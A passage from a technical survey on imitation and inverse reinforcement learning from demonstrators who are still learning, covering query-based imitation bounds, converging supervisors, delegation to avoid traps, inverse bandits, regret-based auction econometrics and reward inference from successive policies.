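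- Theorem 2 states that the true policy remains plausible forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. The designer should therefore set α well below w.
- Theorem 3 assumes that the true policy does remain plausible and that α is below w. At each step, add up the differences between the agent's probability of taking each action itself and the demonstrator's probability of taking it, then cube the total. The expected sum of these cubes over all time is at most s/(1 − α/w), so the agent's choices converge to the demonstrator's.
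- Theorem 4 compares the whole course of events with what would have happened if the demonstrator had acted throughout. It uses the KL divergence, a measure of how easily one can tell two probability distributions apart. Over the first t steps, this is at most s^(1/3)t^(2/3)/(1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w). Divided by t, it goes to zero.
- Theorem 5 concerns a bad event that would have probability p over the first t steps if the demonstrator acted throughout. The probability that it happens under the agent, while the true policy remains plausible, is at most t²s / [27(ln z − ln ln(1 + z))³], where z = (t²s/27p)^(1/3). This goes to zero as p does.

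The numbers in these bounds are very large. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, s is about 4.8 × 10¹⁵. To keep the probability of a bad event below 1% over 1,000 steps, Theorem 5 would require p to be below about 10^(−34,000,000). The guarantee is much more useful for things the demonstrator would never do, because the agent won't do them either while the true policy remains plausible. In this example, the probability that it remains plausible is at least 99%. Cohen and colleagues say they don't know whether the dependence on α can be improved.

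In their toy experiment, the agent did far better than the bounds guarantee. The simulated demonstrator works at a travel agency and chooses restaurants for three clients. For each client, she decides whether the restaurant should have each of four features, such as a Michelin star. She has a fixed probability of saying yes to each feature for each client. Each of these 12 probabilities is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3¹² = 531,441 candidate policies. A client quits if the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of probabilities as under the client's own. With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the agent asked for help an average of about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs with different random seeds.

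Only about three in eight steps involved a request from a client, so the agent queried roughly 4% of the requests. If all the candidates had equal prior weights, s would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so Theorem 1 does not explain why so few queries were enough. The demonstrator was on the agent's list and used the same 12 probabilities throughout, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the demonstrator learns.

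### Can the list include a person who learns?

In principle, the theorems cover a demonstrator who is still learning, because one candidate can describe a whole course of learning. That candidate must give the right probabilities for the person's choices at every stage, including stages that haven't happened yet. If the person learns from something the agent can't see, such as how much they enjoyed a song, the candidate has to average over everything they might have experienced, which may be much more complicated than the person's own learning rule. Cohen and colleagues accept that a computational model will never match a real demonstrator exactly, and they leave approximate matches to later work. If the person is also building a model of the agent, each party's true policy must be among the candidates the other considers, a further difficulty known as the grain-of-truth problem.

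Suppose the list contains only fixed policies, and the demonstrator picks A 70% of the time for the first 1,000 steps and 30% of the time after that. Well before the change, the agent may have asked often enough that only the 70% candidate remains plausible. That candidate's action probabilities add up to 1, so the probability of asking is now zero. Since the agent learns only from the demonstrator's actions, which it no longer sees, it will keep picking A 70% of the time and never find out that the demonstrator has changed.

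Adding the right policy to the list may not solve this. Suppose one candidate never switches from 70% to 30% and has a prior weight of 1/2. For every n, another candidate switches at step n and has a weight of 1/(2n(n + 1)), so the weights add up to 1. The candidate that switches at step 1,000 starts with about a millionth of the weight of the one that never switches. Their relative weight can't change before step 1,000, because until then they make identical predictions. With α = 0.0001, the agent doesn't treat the later switch as plausible, and it stops asking once it has ruled out the early switches. If the demonstrator does switch at step 1,000, the agent misses the change even though the true policy was on the list. Theorem 2's guarantee doesn't cover this case because α is larger than w.

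With α = 10⁻⁹, the agent would almost certainly keep the true policy in the plausible set. But a switch at the current step would then remain plausible until about step 31,600, so the agent would have to ask 40% of the time until then even if the person never switched. The theorems allow for people who change, but the agent must ask many more questions to catch changes it considered unlikely at the start.

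### What if the demonstrator reacts to who is acting?

The history in this model records whether the agent or the demonstrator chose each action, and Theorems 1 to 3 allow the demonstrator to react to that record. Suppose a person gets out of practice as the agent takes over more of the work. The agent will then converge to what the person would do after this history, which is the out-of-practice policy, rather than to what they would have done if they had kept working.

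Theorems 4 and 5 compare what happens when the agent runs with what would happen if the demonstrator acted throughout. They rely on an assumption that Cohen and colleagues call fairness, which is that the demonstrator's policy and the environment may depend on what was done, but not on who did it. The out-of-practice person violates this assumption. Suppose they never make a certain dangerous mistake when they do all the work, but make it 10% of the time after a long break. The mistake has probability zero if they act throughout. It can still happen when the agent is running, because the agent sometimes hands control to a person who is out of practice, and Theorem 5 does not limit how often.

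The fairness assumption also excludes many people who are still learning the task. Someone who gets better only by doing the task will improve less if the agent does it for them, so their policy depends on who acted. The assumption would hold for someone who learns as much from watching the agent as from doing the task.

### Copying the person they will become

If a trainee is still getting used to the controls of a surgical robot, the agent's designers probably want it to copy the skill the trainee ends up with. Balakrishna, Thananjeyan and colleagues (2019) study this case in *On-Policy Robot Imitation Learning from a Converging Supervisor*. As in DAgger, the agent acts and the demonstrator (the "supervisor") says what they would have done in each state. In round i, these answers come from ψᵢ, the demonstrator's policy at that time. But Balakrishna and colleagues judge the agent against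 ψ_N, the demonstrator's policy in the last round, and the agent doesn't have ψ_N's answers during earlier rounds.

The loss in a round is the average squared distance between the agent's actions and the demonstrator's, on the states the agent visited in that round. Static regret is external regret with losses in place of rewards and policies in place of actions. Balakrishna and colleagues prove that

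static regret against ψ_N ≤ static regret against the answers actually given + 4δ Σ Dᵢ,

where Dᵢ is the average distance between the answers of ψᵢ and ψ_N on the states visited in round i, and δ is the largest possible distance between two actions. Replacing an early answer with the final one changes a squared loss by at most 2δ times the distance between the two answers. The proof makes this replacement once for the agent and once for the policy it is compared with, which gives 4δ.

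Under strongly convex losses, DAgger and similar algorithms make the first term grow more slowly than the number of rounds. The extra term also grows more slowly than the number of rounds if the person's answers settle, meaning that in every state the answer in round i differs from all later answers by at most some amount fᵢ, and fᵢ goes to zero. For example, if actions range from −1 to 1 (so δ = 2) and the answer in round i is within 1/i of the final one, the extra term is at most 41.5 after 100 rounds, or about 0.42 per round, and at most 59.9 after 1,000 rounds, or about 0.06 per round. If the person's answers kept shifting by the same amount indefinitely, the extra term per round would not shrink.

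The guarantee requires the person's answers to settle, but not to be good. Balakrishna and colleagues say they implicitly assume the answers improve. A trainee who settles into a bad habit also meets the formal condition, and the agent will learn the habit.

### Doing well in every round

Static regret can hide serious faults, because it compares the agent with one policy that does well on average over all the rounds. Lee and colleagues point out that a car with low static regret could be good at staying in its lane and bad at avoiding collisions. They use dynamic regret instead, which compares the agent in each round with the best policy for the states it met in that round. If fₙ is the loss in round n and θₙ stands for the parameters of the agent's policy, the two measures are

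static regret = Σ fₙ(θₙ) − min over θ of Σ fₙ(θ),
dynamic regret = Σ fₙ(θₙ) − Σ (min over θ of fₙ(θ)).

Dynamic regret is always at least as large as static regret, because the comparison policy can change from round to round. No algorithm can keep it low in general, since the losses might change arbitrarily between rounds. In imitation with a fixed demonstrator, the losses change only because changes in the agent's policy take it to different states. If small changes in policy lead to small changes in the states visited, the agent can keep its dynamic regret low.

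Balakrishna and colleagues show that this also works when the demonstrator is converging. Dynamic regret against ψ_N is at most the dynamic regret against the answers actually given, plus the same extra term, 4δ Σ Dᵢ. To show that regret against the given answers grows more slowly than the number of rounds, they limit how sensitive the agent's path is to its policy. If two policies have parameters a distance x apart, the probability of any set of trajectories may differ between them by at most ηx/2. They then require c > 4GηM, where c measures how sharply the loss curves, G limits how fast the policy's actions change with its parameters, and M is the size of the largest action. If a small correction to the policy could send the robot somewhere completely different, η would be large and the condition would fail.

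One algorithm that meets this bound fits each new policy to the latest round alone. DAgger fits all the rounds together, so it keeps the person's early mistakes in its data. In the example where the answer in round i is off by 1/i, the average of 1,000 answers for the same state is off by about 0.0075, while the latest is off by 0.001. Averaging would have an advantage with a real person, whose answers vary from one occasion to the next. The theory leaves out this variation by assuming each version of the demonstrator always gives the same answer in the same state.

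In the experiments, the improving demonstrator was PETS, an algorithm that learns how the robot moves and plans ahead to choose each action, rather than a person. Planning is slow, so Balakrishna and colleagues trained a faster policy to imitate PETS while PETS was still learning. On two simulated robot-arm tasks, the imitator performed about as well as PETS and ran up to 80 times faster. On a physical da Vinci surgical robot, it chose actions about 20 times faster, but limits on how often the robot accepts commands reduced the overall speedup to about 1.5 times. These results show that an agent can copy a planner while the planner improves, but not whether a person's answers settle quickly enough and in every state, as the theorem requires.

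### Delegating to avoid traps

An agent can also rely on the demonstrator for safety while it learns to outperform them. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies an agent that sees the rewards but does not know how its actions affect the world. Some actions may lead to a trap, a state that permanently reduces how much reward the agent can earn. Suppose one of two buttons gives a reward of 1 each time and the other ends all rewards forever. An agent with no other information can't find out which is which without risking all future rewards. But if it can delegate, it can let a human advisor take the next action and watch what they do. If it knows that the advisor always presses the safe button, it can identify that button by delegating once.

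Kosoy calls an advisor ε-sane if, in every state, they never take an action that reduces the reward obtainable in the long run, and they take some long-run optimal action with probability greater than ε. They can otherwise choose badly. For example, no arm in a bandit reduces the reward obtainable in the long run, so someone who picks arms at random is ε-sane as long as ε is less than 1 divided by the number of arms. An agent that always delegated to this person would do no better than chance.

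The agent starts with a finite number of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the advisor's policy. It picks one at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis gives the advisor zero probability of taking that action, and if so, it delegates to the advisor instead. It also discards hypotheses whose probability has fallen below a threshold. The check works because a sane advisor never enters a trap, so any action they might take is safe. Cohen and colleagues' agent takes an action roughly as often as the demonstrator would, while Kosoy's can take it every time, even if the advisor rarely does.

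With a discount rate γ, the agent plans over roughly H = 1/(1 − γ) steps. Kosoy proves that its total regret is of order H^(3/4) and that it delegates on the order of H^(1/4) times. If H grows from 10,000 to 100 million, the bound on regret per step falls tenfold and the bound on the number of delegations rises tenfold.

These assumptions about the advisor are weaker than Kosoy's earlier ones. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the advisor knew the environment and the reward, and the agent knew neither. As *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* explains, the proof for that setting required the optimal action to be the advisor's most likely choice. Letting the agent see the reward allowed Kosoy to relax this requirement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2019), acknowledges that the models still make many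 unrealistic simplifying assumptions.

One of these assumptions is that the advisor's policy depends only on the current state, so the theorem does not cover an advisor whose habits change, even one who is sane at every moment. It also does not cover a trainee who has even a small chance of entering a trap in their first week, because they are not ε-sane. The agent may conclude from watching such a trainee that a fatal action is safe.

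## What do a demonstrator's explorations reveal about rewards?

Someone who already knows the best arm of a bandit pulls it every time, so their choices don't show how much worse the other arms are. A demonstrator who doesn't yet know the rewards has to try the other arms too, and how long they keep trying an arm depends on how bad it is. Russell asked in 1998 whether an observer could work out a person's reward function by watching them while they learn, rather than afterwards.

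The time a demonstrator spends on a worse arm can indicate how much worse it is, because rewards are noisy. Suppose each pull gives a reward of 1 or 0 at random. After n pulls, the average reward is usually within about 1/√n of the arm's true average, so a difference of Δ between two arms only becomes clear after roughly 1/Δ² pulls. An arm that is worse by 0.05 therefore takes about 100 times as long to rule out as one that is worse by 0.5. The person who chose B twice and then stayed with A settled too early to reveal the size of the difference, so their six choices fitted a difference of any size.

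### The inverse bandit problem

Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) turned Russell's question into a precise problem in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*. Unlike the robot in the assistive bandit, the agent only watches. It sees which arms a demonstrator pulls over T rounds, in a single run, but never sees a reward. It must estimate each arm's average reward, which lies between 0 and 1. Adding the same amount to every arm's reward would not change the demonstrator's behaviour, so Guo and colleagues tell the agent the best arm's average reward, but not which arm is best. Without this number, the agent could still estimate how far each arm falls short of the best.

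Let E[N_a(T)] be the expected number of times that the demonstrator pulls arm a. For any arm except the best, Guo and colleagues prove that the agent's expected error is at least

(1/16) · min{1/√E[N_a(T)], 1}

in one of two bandits: the actual one, or another that differs from it only in the average reward of arm a. The bound has to allow for two bandits because an agent that always guessed the same number might happen to be right about one of them. The theorem covers arms that pay 0 or 1 and have averages between 1/4 and 3/4.

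The proof bounds how well anyone could tell the two bandits apart. The demonstrator's choices can differ between them only because arm a gave different rewards, so the choices contain no more information about arm a than its rewards do. If the demonstrator pulls the arm n times, noise hides any difference much smaller than 1/√n. Guo and colleagues set the difference at about 0.31/√n, which is small enough that the agent will often mistake one bandit for the other.

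The bound is 0.00625 with 100 expected pulls and 0.000625 with 10,000. It applies to every demonstrator and every estimation method, even if the agent sees all the rewards.

### Why low regret is not enough

The bound specifies how much exploration the agent needs, but a demonstrator can explore a lot and still reveal very little about the rewards. Guo and colleagues give the example of someone who pulls arms at random for about the first T^(2/3) of T rounds, then sticks with the arm that has the highest observed average reward. This person's regret, relative to always pulling the arm with the highest true average reward, grows more slowly than T, so their average loss per round shrinks. But the length of their trial period doesn't depend on the rewards, so their choices show which arm did best but not by how much.

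The agent therefore needs a demonstrator who gives up sooner on worse arms. Even then, pull counts alone are not enough to estimate an arm's gap Δ. In standard theory, a good learner pulls the arm about c·ln T/Δ² times, so the agent might estimate Δ as √(c·ln T/N), where N is the number of pulls. But the constant c depends on the demonstrator's method and can vary between arms. If the agent's c is twice the true one, its estimate is 41% too high, however long it watches.

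### Reading the gap from the moment of switching

Guo and colleagues solve this by assuming that the agent knows the demonstrator's algorithm. They study two well-known algorithms, which both track the uncertainty in each arm's average. In the standard version, this uncertainty is a width C = √(2 ln T/n) for an arm with n pulls.

A demonstrator who uses successive arm elimination pulls all the remaining arms in turn and drops an arm when its average falls 2C or more below the leader's. The difference between the averages has only just reached 2C when the arm is dropped, so the agent can use the value of 2C at that moment as its estimate of the gap. Over 10,000 rounds, for example, an arm dropped after 295 pulls has an estimated gap of 0.50, and one dropped after 1,179 pulls has an estimated gap of 0.25. This is the counting method with c = 8, a value the agent can get only by knowing the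 algorithm.

An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) demonstrator adds a bonus C to each arm's average reward and pulls the arm with the highest total. Rarely tried arms get a larger bonus, so the demonstrator never drops an arm for good. To estimate how much lower arm a's average reward is than that of the most-pulled arm, the agent finds the last time the demonstrator pulled arm a before going back to the most-pulled arm. The two totals are almost equal at that point, so the gap in average reward is about C_a − C_best. If the demonstrator has pulled arm a 100 times and the best arm 9,900 times, the bonuses are 0.43 and 0.04, which gives a gap of about 0.39.

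For both algorithms, Guo and colleagues prove that, when T is large enough, the expected error is at most a constant times √(ln(E[N_a(T)]√K)/E[N_a(T)]), where K is the number of arms. This matches the lower bound except for the constant and the logarithm. The agent does nearly as well as if it had seen every reward and averaged them.

If the agent knows the type of algorithm but not the constant in the widths, all of its estimated gaps will be wrong by the same factor, so it can still tell when one arm's gap is twice another's.

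### Better estimates cost the demonstrator more

A skilled learner rarely pulls bad arms, which leaves the agent with little evidence. With the standard widths, the demonstrator's regret grows like ln T, and so does the number of times they pull each bad arm. The agent's error therefore shrinks roughly like 1/√(ln T), so halving the error it had after 1,000 rounds would take about 10¹² rounds.

Guo and colleagues also consider demonstrators who use wider margins and so explore more. The demonstrator's regret then grows like T^α, for some α between 0 and 1, and the agent's error shrinks roughly like T^(−α/2). With α = 1/2, the agent needs only about 16,000 rounds to halve the error it had after 1,000, but the demonstrator's regret quadruples over the same period. When there are two arms, the error is about √(Δ/R), where R is the demonstrator's expected regret, so halving the agent's error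 requires four times as much regret from the demonstrator, whatever the value of α.

In simulations of a UCB demonstrator choosing between two arms with average rewards of 1 and 1/2, the squared error was almost exactly inversely proportional to regret. The results for α = 0.15 and α = 0.25 lay on the same line. In a four-arm test, the worst arms were the hardest to estimate because the demonstrator soon stopped pulling them.

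Guo and colleagues also applied the method to battery charging, where researchers use bandit algorithms, treating each charging protocol as an arm, to find the one that gives the longest battery life. They had a UCB algorithm search among 20 protocols, with lifetimes fitted to laboratory data and physical simulations, and estimated those lifetimes from the algorithm's choices alone. The estimates improved as the search went on. In practice, researchers could use the method to learn how good the rejected protocols were without repeating the experiments. The method suits this setting because the demonstrator is a program whose rules the agent can look up. Guo and colleagues point out that people are known to randomize their choices, and neither of their estimators allows for this.

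### When the observer doesn't know how the demonstrator learns

Economists face a similar problem when they try to infer what bidders in an auction are willing to pay. The usual approach assumes bidders have reached an equilibrium, in which each one's strategy is a best response to the others'. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, assume only that each bidder has low external regret, meaning that no single fixed bid would have done much better. Their method doesn't require knowing how the bidder learns.

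Their bidders are advertisers competing for places next to search results. An advertiser pays only when someone clicks on the advertisement, and each click is worth a fixed amount v that only the advertiser knows. The auction records show what every other bid would have brought. Suppose that, per 1,000 searches, a higher bid would have brought 20 more clicks and cost $30 more, and a lower bid would have lost 40 clicks and saved $30. If the advertiser has no regret about passing up either bid, the higher bid implies that v is at most $1.50, and the lower bid implies that v is at least $0.75. If we allow a regret of up to $2 per 1,000 searches, the range widens to between $0.70 and $1.60.

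In general, every alternative bid b gives the inequality

v · ΔP(b) ≤ ΔC(b) + ε,

where ΔP(b) is the change in average clicks, ΔC(b) is the change in average cost, and ε is the regret allowed. The result is a set of possible pairs of v and ε. For each ε, the possible values of v form an interval, and if that interval is empty, the advertiser's regret must have been larger.

Low regret is informative in the auction because the observer knows the clicks and costs that would have followed from every bid, and lacks only v. The observer in the explore-then-commit example didn't know what reward any arm would have given, so low regret revealed nothing about the margin there.

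Nekipelov and colleagues prove that with N sampled auctions, the error in estimating the set shrinks at least as fast as (ln N/N)^(1/3) under mild smoothness conditions. Methods that assume equilibrium achieve N^(−1/3) under similar conditions, so the weaker assumption slows the guaranteed rate by only a logarithmic factor. More data locates the set more precisely, but if several values of v fit the advertiser's behaviour, they will still fit it however many auctions are sampled.

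To get a single number, Nekipelov and colleagues pick the value that gives the advertiser the least regret relative to what they could have earned. They applied this to a week of data from nine advertisers on Microsoft's Bing who changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour. The average bid was around 60% of the inferred value. For almost 30% of the advertisements in each account, some value gave practically no regret, while the regret of the others was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40%. Nekipelov and colleagues take this to mean that advertisers were still learning when they made many of the bids. Because the method picks the value that makes the bids look best, an advertiser who bid too low all week will appear to value clicks less than they do.

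*An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) applies the same principle to bidders in an experiment. It tries every whole-number value from 1 to 60 and keeps the one with the least regret. *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (2019) extends the approach to demonstrators with several unknown values instead of one.

### Recovering beliefs instead of rewards

A person who is still learning acts on their beliefs about the rewards, which may be wrong. If a good arm happens to give low rewards the first few times they try it, they will avoid it for a while. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) try to recover these beliefs round by round, instead of the true rewards.

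They study demonstrators who choose at random, with probabilities that depend on their beliefs. The best-known method of this kind is Thompson sampling, in which the demonstrator draws a plausible average reward for each arm from their current beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest draw. They end up choosing each arm as often as they think it is the best one. It is hard to work backwards from these probabilities to the beliefs, so Petriconi and colleagues define a similar family of rules for which this is easy:

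q_a = v((μ_a − κ)/σ_a).

Here q_a is the probability of choosing arm a, μ_a is the average reward the demonstrator expects from it, and σ_a is how uncertain they are about that average. The function v rises from 0 to 1, like the cumulative normal distribution. The number κ is the same for every arm and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To recover the beliefs, let z_a be the number for which v(z_a) = q_a. Then z_a = (μ_a − κ)/σ_a, which rearranges to μ_a = σ_a z_a + κ. Subtracting one arm from another removes κ:

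μ₁ − μ₂ = σ₁z₁ − σ₂z₂.

The agent can calculate σ without seeing any rewards. When rewards have normally distributed noise and the arms are independent, 1/σ_a² = 1/(initial variance) + (number of pulls of arm a)/(noise variance). If both variances are 1, σ_a falls from 1 to 0.5 after three pulls. The agent needs to know both variances to do this calculation.

Suppose two arms each have uncertainty σ = 1, and let v be the normal distribution function. A demonstrator who chooses the first arm with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2 has z₁ = 0.84 and z₂ = −0.84, so they believe the first arm is better by about 1.68. If both uncertainties were 0.5 and the probabilities were the same, they would believe the gap was only 0.84, because a more experienced demonstrator needs a smaller difference to be equally confident.

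The answer also depends on the choice rule. A Thompson sampler with σ = 1 who chose the first arm 80% of the time would believe that the gap between the arms is 1.19. With a different v, the one Petriconi and colleagues use in most of their simulations, the gap would be 2.07.

### How accurately the agent must know the probabilities

An agent normally has to estimate the choice probabilities, and a small error matters more when the demonstrator is nearly certain, because their behavior then changes very little with the size of the gap they believe in. In the example with the normal distribution, estimating 0.805 instead of 0.8 shifts the inferred gap by about 0.04. If the true probability is 0.99, estimating 0.995 shifts it by about 0.5.

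Petriconi and colleagues therefore only count rounds in which the demonstrator chose an arm other than their most-pulled one, and in which both of these arms had a probability of at least some threshold m. If every estimated probability is within η of the true one, the error in the believed gap in such a round is at most

(σ₁ + σ₂) · c · η,

where c is the steepest slope of the inverse of v over the range that these probabilities can cover. A higher threshold makes c smaller but leaves fewer rounds to use.

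For the whole run, they add up the errors in the rounds that count and divide by T. They prove that the result is at most

cη[((√2·s + 1)√G + 2s)/√T + (t* + 1)/T],

where s is the standard deviation of the reward noise, t* is the number of rounds spent on arms other than the most-pulled one, and G measures how much the rewards could tell the demonstrator. G typically grows like ln T, so the bound goes to zero if the demonstrator spends a shrinking share of rounds on other arms. This doesn't mean that the agent's picture of the beliefs keeps improving. The average falls partly because the demonstrator settles on one arm and later rounds no longer count.

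The agent can't accurately estimate the probability of a choice from seeing it once. One solution is to watch a demonstrator who updates their beliefs only after each batch of n choices, so that the agent can count how often they choose each arm within a batch. With two arms and 20 batches of 1,000 choices, a standard bound puts all the estimates within about 0.06 of the truth with 95% confidence. An error of that size can still make a believed gap of 1.68 look like 2.2. For a standard error of 0.005 when the probability is 0.8, the agent would need 6,400 choices made with the same beliefs. Larger batches make the estimates more accurate, but the demonstrator's policy must then stay fixed for longer, which slows their learning.

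Petriconi and colleagues also allow for demonstrators who only roughly follow the assumed rule. If the demonstrator's choice probabilities differ from the rule's by at most ε, then ε replaces η in the bound. The bound also grows by any difference between the demonstrator's believed gaps and those of someone who updated their beliefs in the assumed way. This difference is zero for a Thompson sampler with the same initial beliefs, because only their way of choosing differs.

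Petriconi and colleagues tested this on simulated demonstrators that chose among four arms over 2,000 rounds, using algorithms that included Thompson sampling and two other randomized methods. The average error in the rounds that counted levelled off once the demonstrators had mostly settled on an arm, while the error averaged over all rounds kept falling. Using the wrong v produced a lasting but limited error. The conditions were favourable, because the agent was given the exact choice probabilities and the threshold of 0.4 meant that only rounds in which the demonstrator was almost equally likely to choose either of two arms counted. Petriconi and colleagues also left out runs in which the demonstrator strayed too far from the assumed rule for the theorem to apply.

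### Beliefs about what makes an option good

In many real decisions the options are different every time, and people learn which features matter. Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, study doctors who match donated livers with patients on a waiting list. Each possible match has eight features, such as the patient's age and the difference in weight between donor and patient. In the model, the reward from a match is a weighted sum of its features, and the doctors learn the weights from experience. The agent sees only the matches and tries to recover the true weights and what the doctors believed about them at every point in time.

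One of their methods assumes that the doctors update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. It starts with a guess at the true weights and the doctors' initial beliefs, and uses that guess to simulate rewards that would explain the observed choices. It then adjusts the guess to fit these rewards better, and repeats. The other method assumes only that beliefs tend to change a little at a time. It can follow people who learn in unexpected ways, but it doesn't estimate the true weights.

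Hüyük and colleagues tested both methods on real patient and organ data with simulated decision-makers. The table gives the average error in the estimated beliefs, summed over the eight weights, for four of the seven decision-makers. Standard IRL here means a Bayesian method that assumes the demonstrator already knows the true weights.

| Simulated decision-maker | Guessing equal weights | Standard IRL | Bayes' rule method | Gradual-change method |
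|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the weights from the start | 0.477 | 0.252 | 0.120 | 0.201 |
| Learns by Thompson sampling | 0.395 | 0.206 | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| Learns everything at one moment | 0.238 | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.150 |
| Learns, then partly forgets | 0.238 | 0.154 | 0.147 | 0.140 |

The Bayes' rule method did best when its assumption was right and barely beat guessing when the decision-maker learned everything at once. For the decision-maker who partly forgot, neither method was much better than standard IRL. Each result comes from only five runs. Running standard IRL separately on each period gave worse estimates than running it on all the data together, because each period had too few decisions.

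Another method they tried assumes that later choices are better than earlier ones and so earn more reward. Its estimates of the true weights were much worse than guesses, because patients who arrive later may be sicker. *IBCB* (2024) develops the idea for demonstrators who update in batches, and replaces the repeated simulation with a single optimization problem that is quick to solve. On one test dataset, its fit score was about 0.84, compared with 0.82 for Bayesian IRL.

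Hüyük and colleagues then applied the gradual-change method to actual liver transplants in the United States from 1995 to 2020. It found that two blood measurements, creatinine and INR (a measure of clotting), had little influence in 2000 and became much more important over the following years. A new score for the severity of liver disease, which gave these two measurements the most weight, came into use in 2002. Their importance fell as more patients received exceptions to the score and rose again after a cap on exceptions in 2015, although the method was given no information about any of these events.

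The timing suggests that the method detected real changes in how doctors allocated livers. It is less clear that these were changes in belief, since a doctor who thought the new score was a mistake but followed it anyway would have made the same choices as one who was convinced by it. Hüyük and colleagues claim only that their method describes how people are in effect behaving, not that it identifies anyone's real intentions.

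## What do successive improvements in a policy reveal about its goal?

Someone learning a board game plays differently from one evening to the next, so an agent that watches several evenings sees several policies, each presumably better than the last. *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) describes Bob, who speaks only French and watches Alice learn a traditional game by playing against her Japanese grandfather. Alice practises until she can beat him, but he isn't an expert, so Bob has never seen anyone play well. Could Bob still work out the aim of the game from how Alice's play changed, and then beat them both?

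To infer a person's goal from how their policy improves, an observer needs to know how people learn from experience. If a known rule computes the next policy from the current policy and the reward, an observer that has seen both policies can try to work backwards to the reward.

### From two policies to a reward

The rule that Jacq and colleagues use is soft policy improvement. The person works out how good each action is if they carry on with their current policy π₁ afterwards, then shifts towards the better actions. Let Q₁(s, a) be that value, counting both future rewards and α times the entropy of future choices. The next policy is

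π₂(a | s) = exp(Q₁(s, a) / α) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A person who has finished learning follows the same formula, except that their action-values then describe the policy they are already using.

Taking logarithms gives α log π₂(a | s) = Q₁(s, a) + f(s), where f(s) = −α log Z(s). The values also satisfy

Q₁(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[Q₁(s′, a′) − α log π₁(a′ | s′)],

where π₁ chooses a′. Replacing Q₁ with α log π₂ − f on both sides leaves the average of log π₁ − log π₂ at the next state, which is the KL divergence between the two policies there. Rearranging gives

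α log π₂(a | s) + αγE[KL(π₁‖π₂) at s′] = r(s, a) + f(s) − γE[f(s′)].

An agent that knows both policies, α, γ and the transition probabilities can compute the left-hand side. The right-hand side is the true reward plus a potential shaping term. α multiplies everything on the left, so a wrong guess at α only rescales the inferred reward.

The person who chooses between home and the park shows what the divergence term does. Suppose they have the park-loving reward, 1.10 for each step that ends in the park and 0 for each that ends at home, with γ = 0.5 and α = 1. At first, they choose the park half the time when at home, but only one time in ten when already at the park. After one soft improvement, they choose the park 68% of the time from either place. After a second, they choose it 75% of the time, which is optimal.

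An agent that mistook the 68% policy for the finished one could explain it with a reward of 0.76 for ending in the park. This estimate is too low, because the person made that improvement while they were still leaving the park almost every time they got there, which made going there seem less worthwhile. The divergence is 0.74 in the park, where their behaviour changed a lot, and 0.07 at home. Adding half the difference, 0.34, raises the estimate to 1.10.

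The agent has now inferred the reward, up to shaping, from two suboptimal policies. It still can't tell the park-loving reward from the park-hating one, because a person with the park-hating reward who started the same way would also move to 68% and then 75%. Jacq and colleagues prove that shaping never changes a soft improvement, so observing more improvements would not help the agent distinguish the two rewards.

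The agent can resolve this ambiguity by assuming that the reward depends only on the state. In a deterministic environment, this assumption can determine the reward up to a constant. In the park example, the agent would conclude that each step in the park is worth 2.20 more than a step at home. But it would reach the same conclusion if the person really had the park-hating reward, which also depends on the action.

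### Overtaking the demonstrator

Jacq and colleagues first gave the agent exact policies in a small grid world. The first policy chose actions at random and scored −19.7, and one soft improvement raised the score to 0.72. From these two policies, the agent inferred a reward whose best policy scored 5.68, the highest possible.

The agent normally sees actions rather than policies, so it has to estimate the policy at each stage by fitting one to the recorded run. Each pair of successive policies gives the true reward plus a different shaping term, because Z(s) changes from one improvement to the next. The algorithm looks for a single reward that matches every pair when each pair has its own shaping term.

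Jacq and colleagues tried this with 1,000 state-action pairs per stage and four kinds of simulated demonstrator. The agent assumed that all of them used soft policy improvement with α = 0.7, but only one kind used soft policy improvement, and its α was 0.3. The scores are averages over ten runs.

| How the demonstrator learned | Improvements observed | Demonstrator's best score | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
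| Soft policy improvement | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the optimal policy | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The agent fell slightly behind the Q-learning demonstrator, by less than the typical spread between runs.

They then ran experiments with four simulated robots that learned with PPO, a widely used training algorithm. On a scale where 0 is the demonstrator's first observed policy and 1 is its last, the agent scored 1.54 on a reaching task and 1.40 and 1.53 on two running tasks. With the fourth robot, a one-legged hopper, it scored −0.99. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the hopper fell over so often early in training that the agent mistook lying on the ground for a goal, but they did not test this.

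Scores above 1 are less impressive than they sound, because the experimenters stopped showing the demonstrator's progress well before it peaked and the agent also practised for 2 million steps of its own. The results show that the inferred reward was good enough to continue the improvement, but not that the agent would beat a fully trained demonstrator.

### Following the gradient

Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, object that people make mistakes as they learn and don't improve at every step. They assume that the demonstrator's policy has adjustable parameters θ and that each update moves θ in the direction that increases expected total reward fastest. Such an update can still make the policy worse if the step is too large.

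They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights ω. The expected total reward is then ω₁ times the expected discounted total of the first feature, plus ω₂ times that of the second, and so on. Let G be the matrix that shows how fast each of these totals changes with each parameter. The slope of the total reward is Gω, so an update with step size η is

θₜ₊₁ − θₜ = ηₜGₜω.

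If the agent knows everything here except ω, it can choose the weights that make the squared differences between the two sides as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives

ω = (Σ ηₜ²GₜᵀGₜ)⁻¹ Σ ηₜGₜᵀ(θₜ₊₁ − θₜ).

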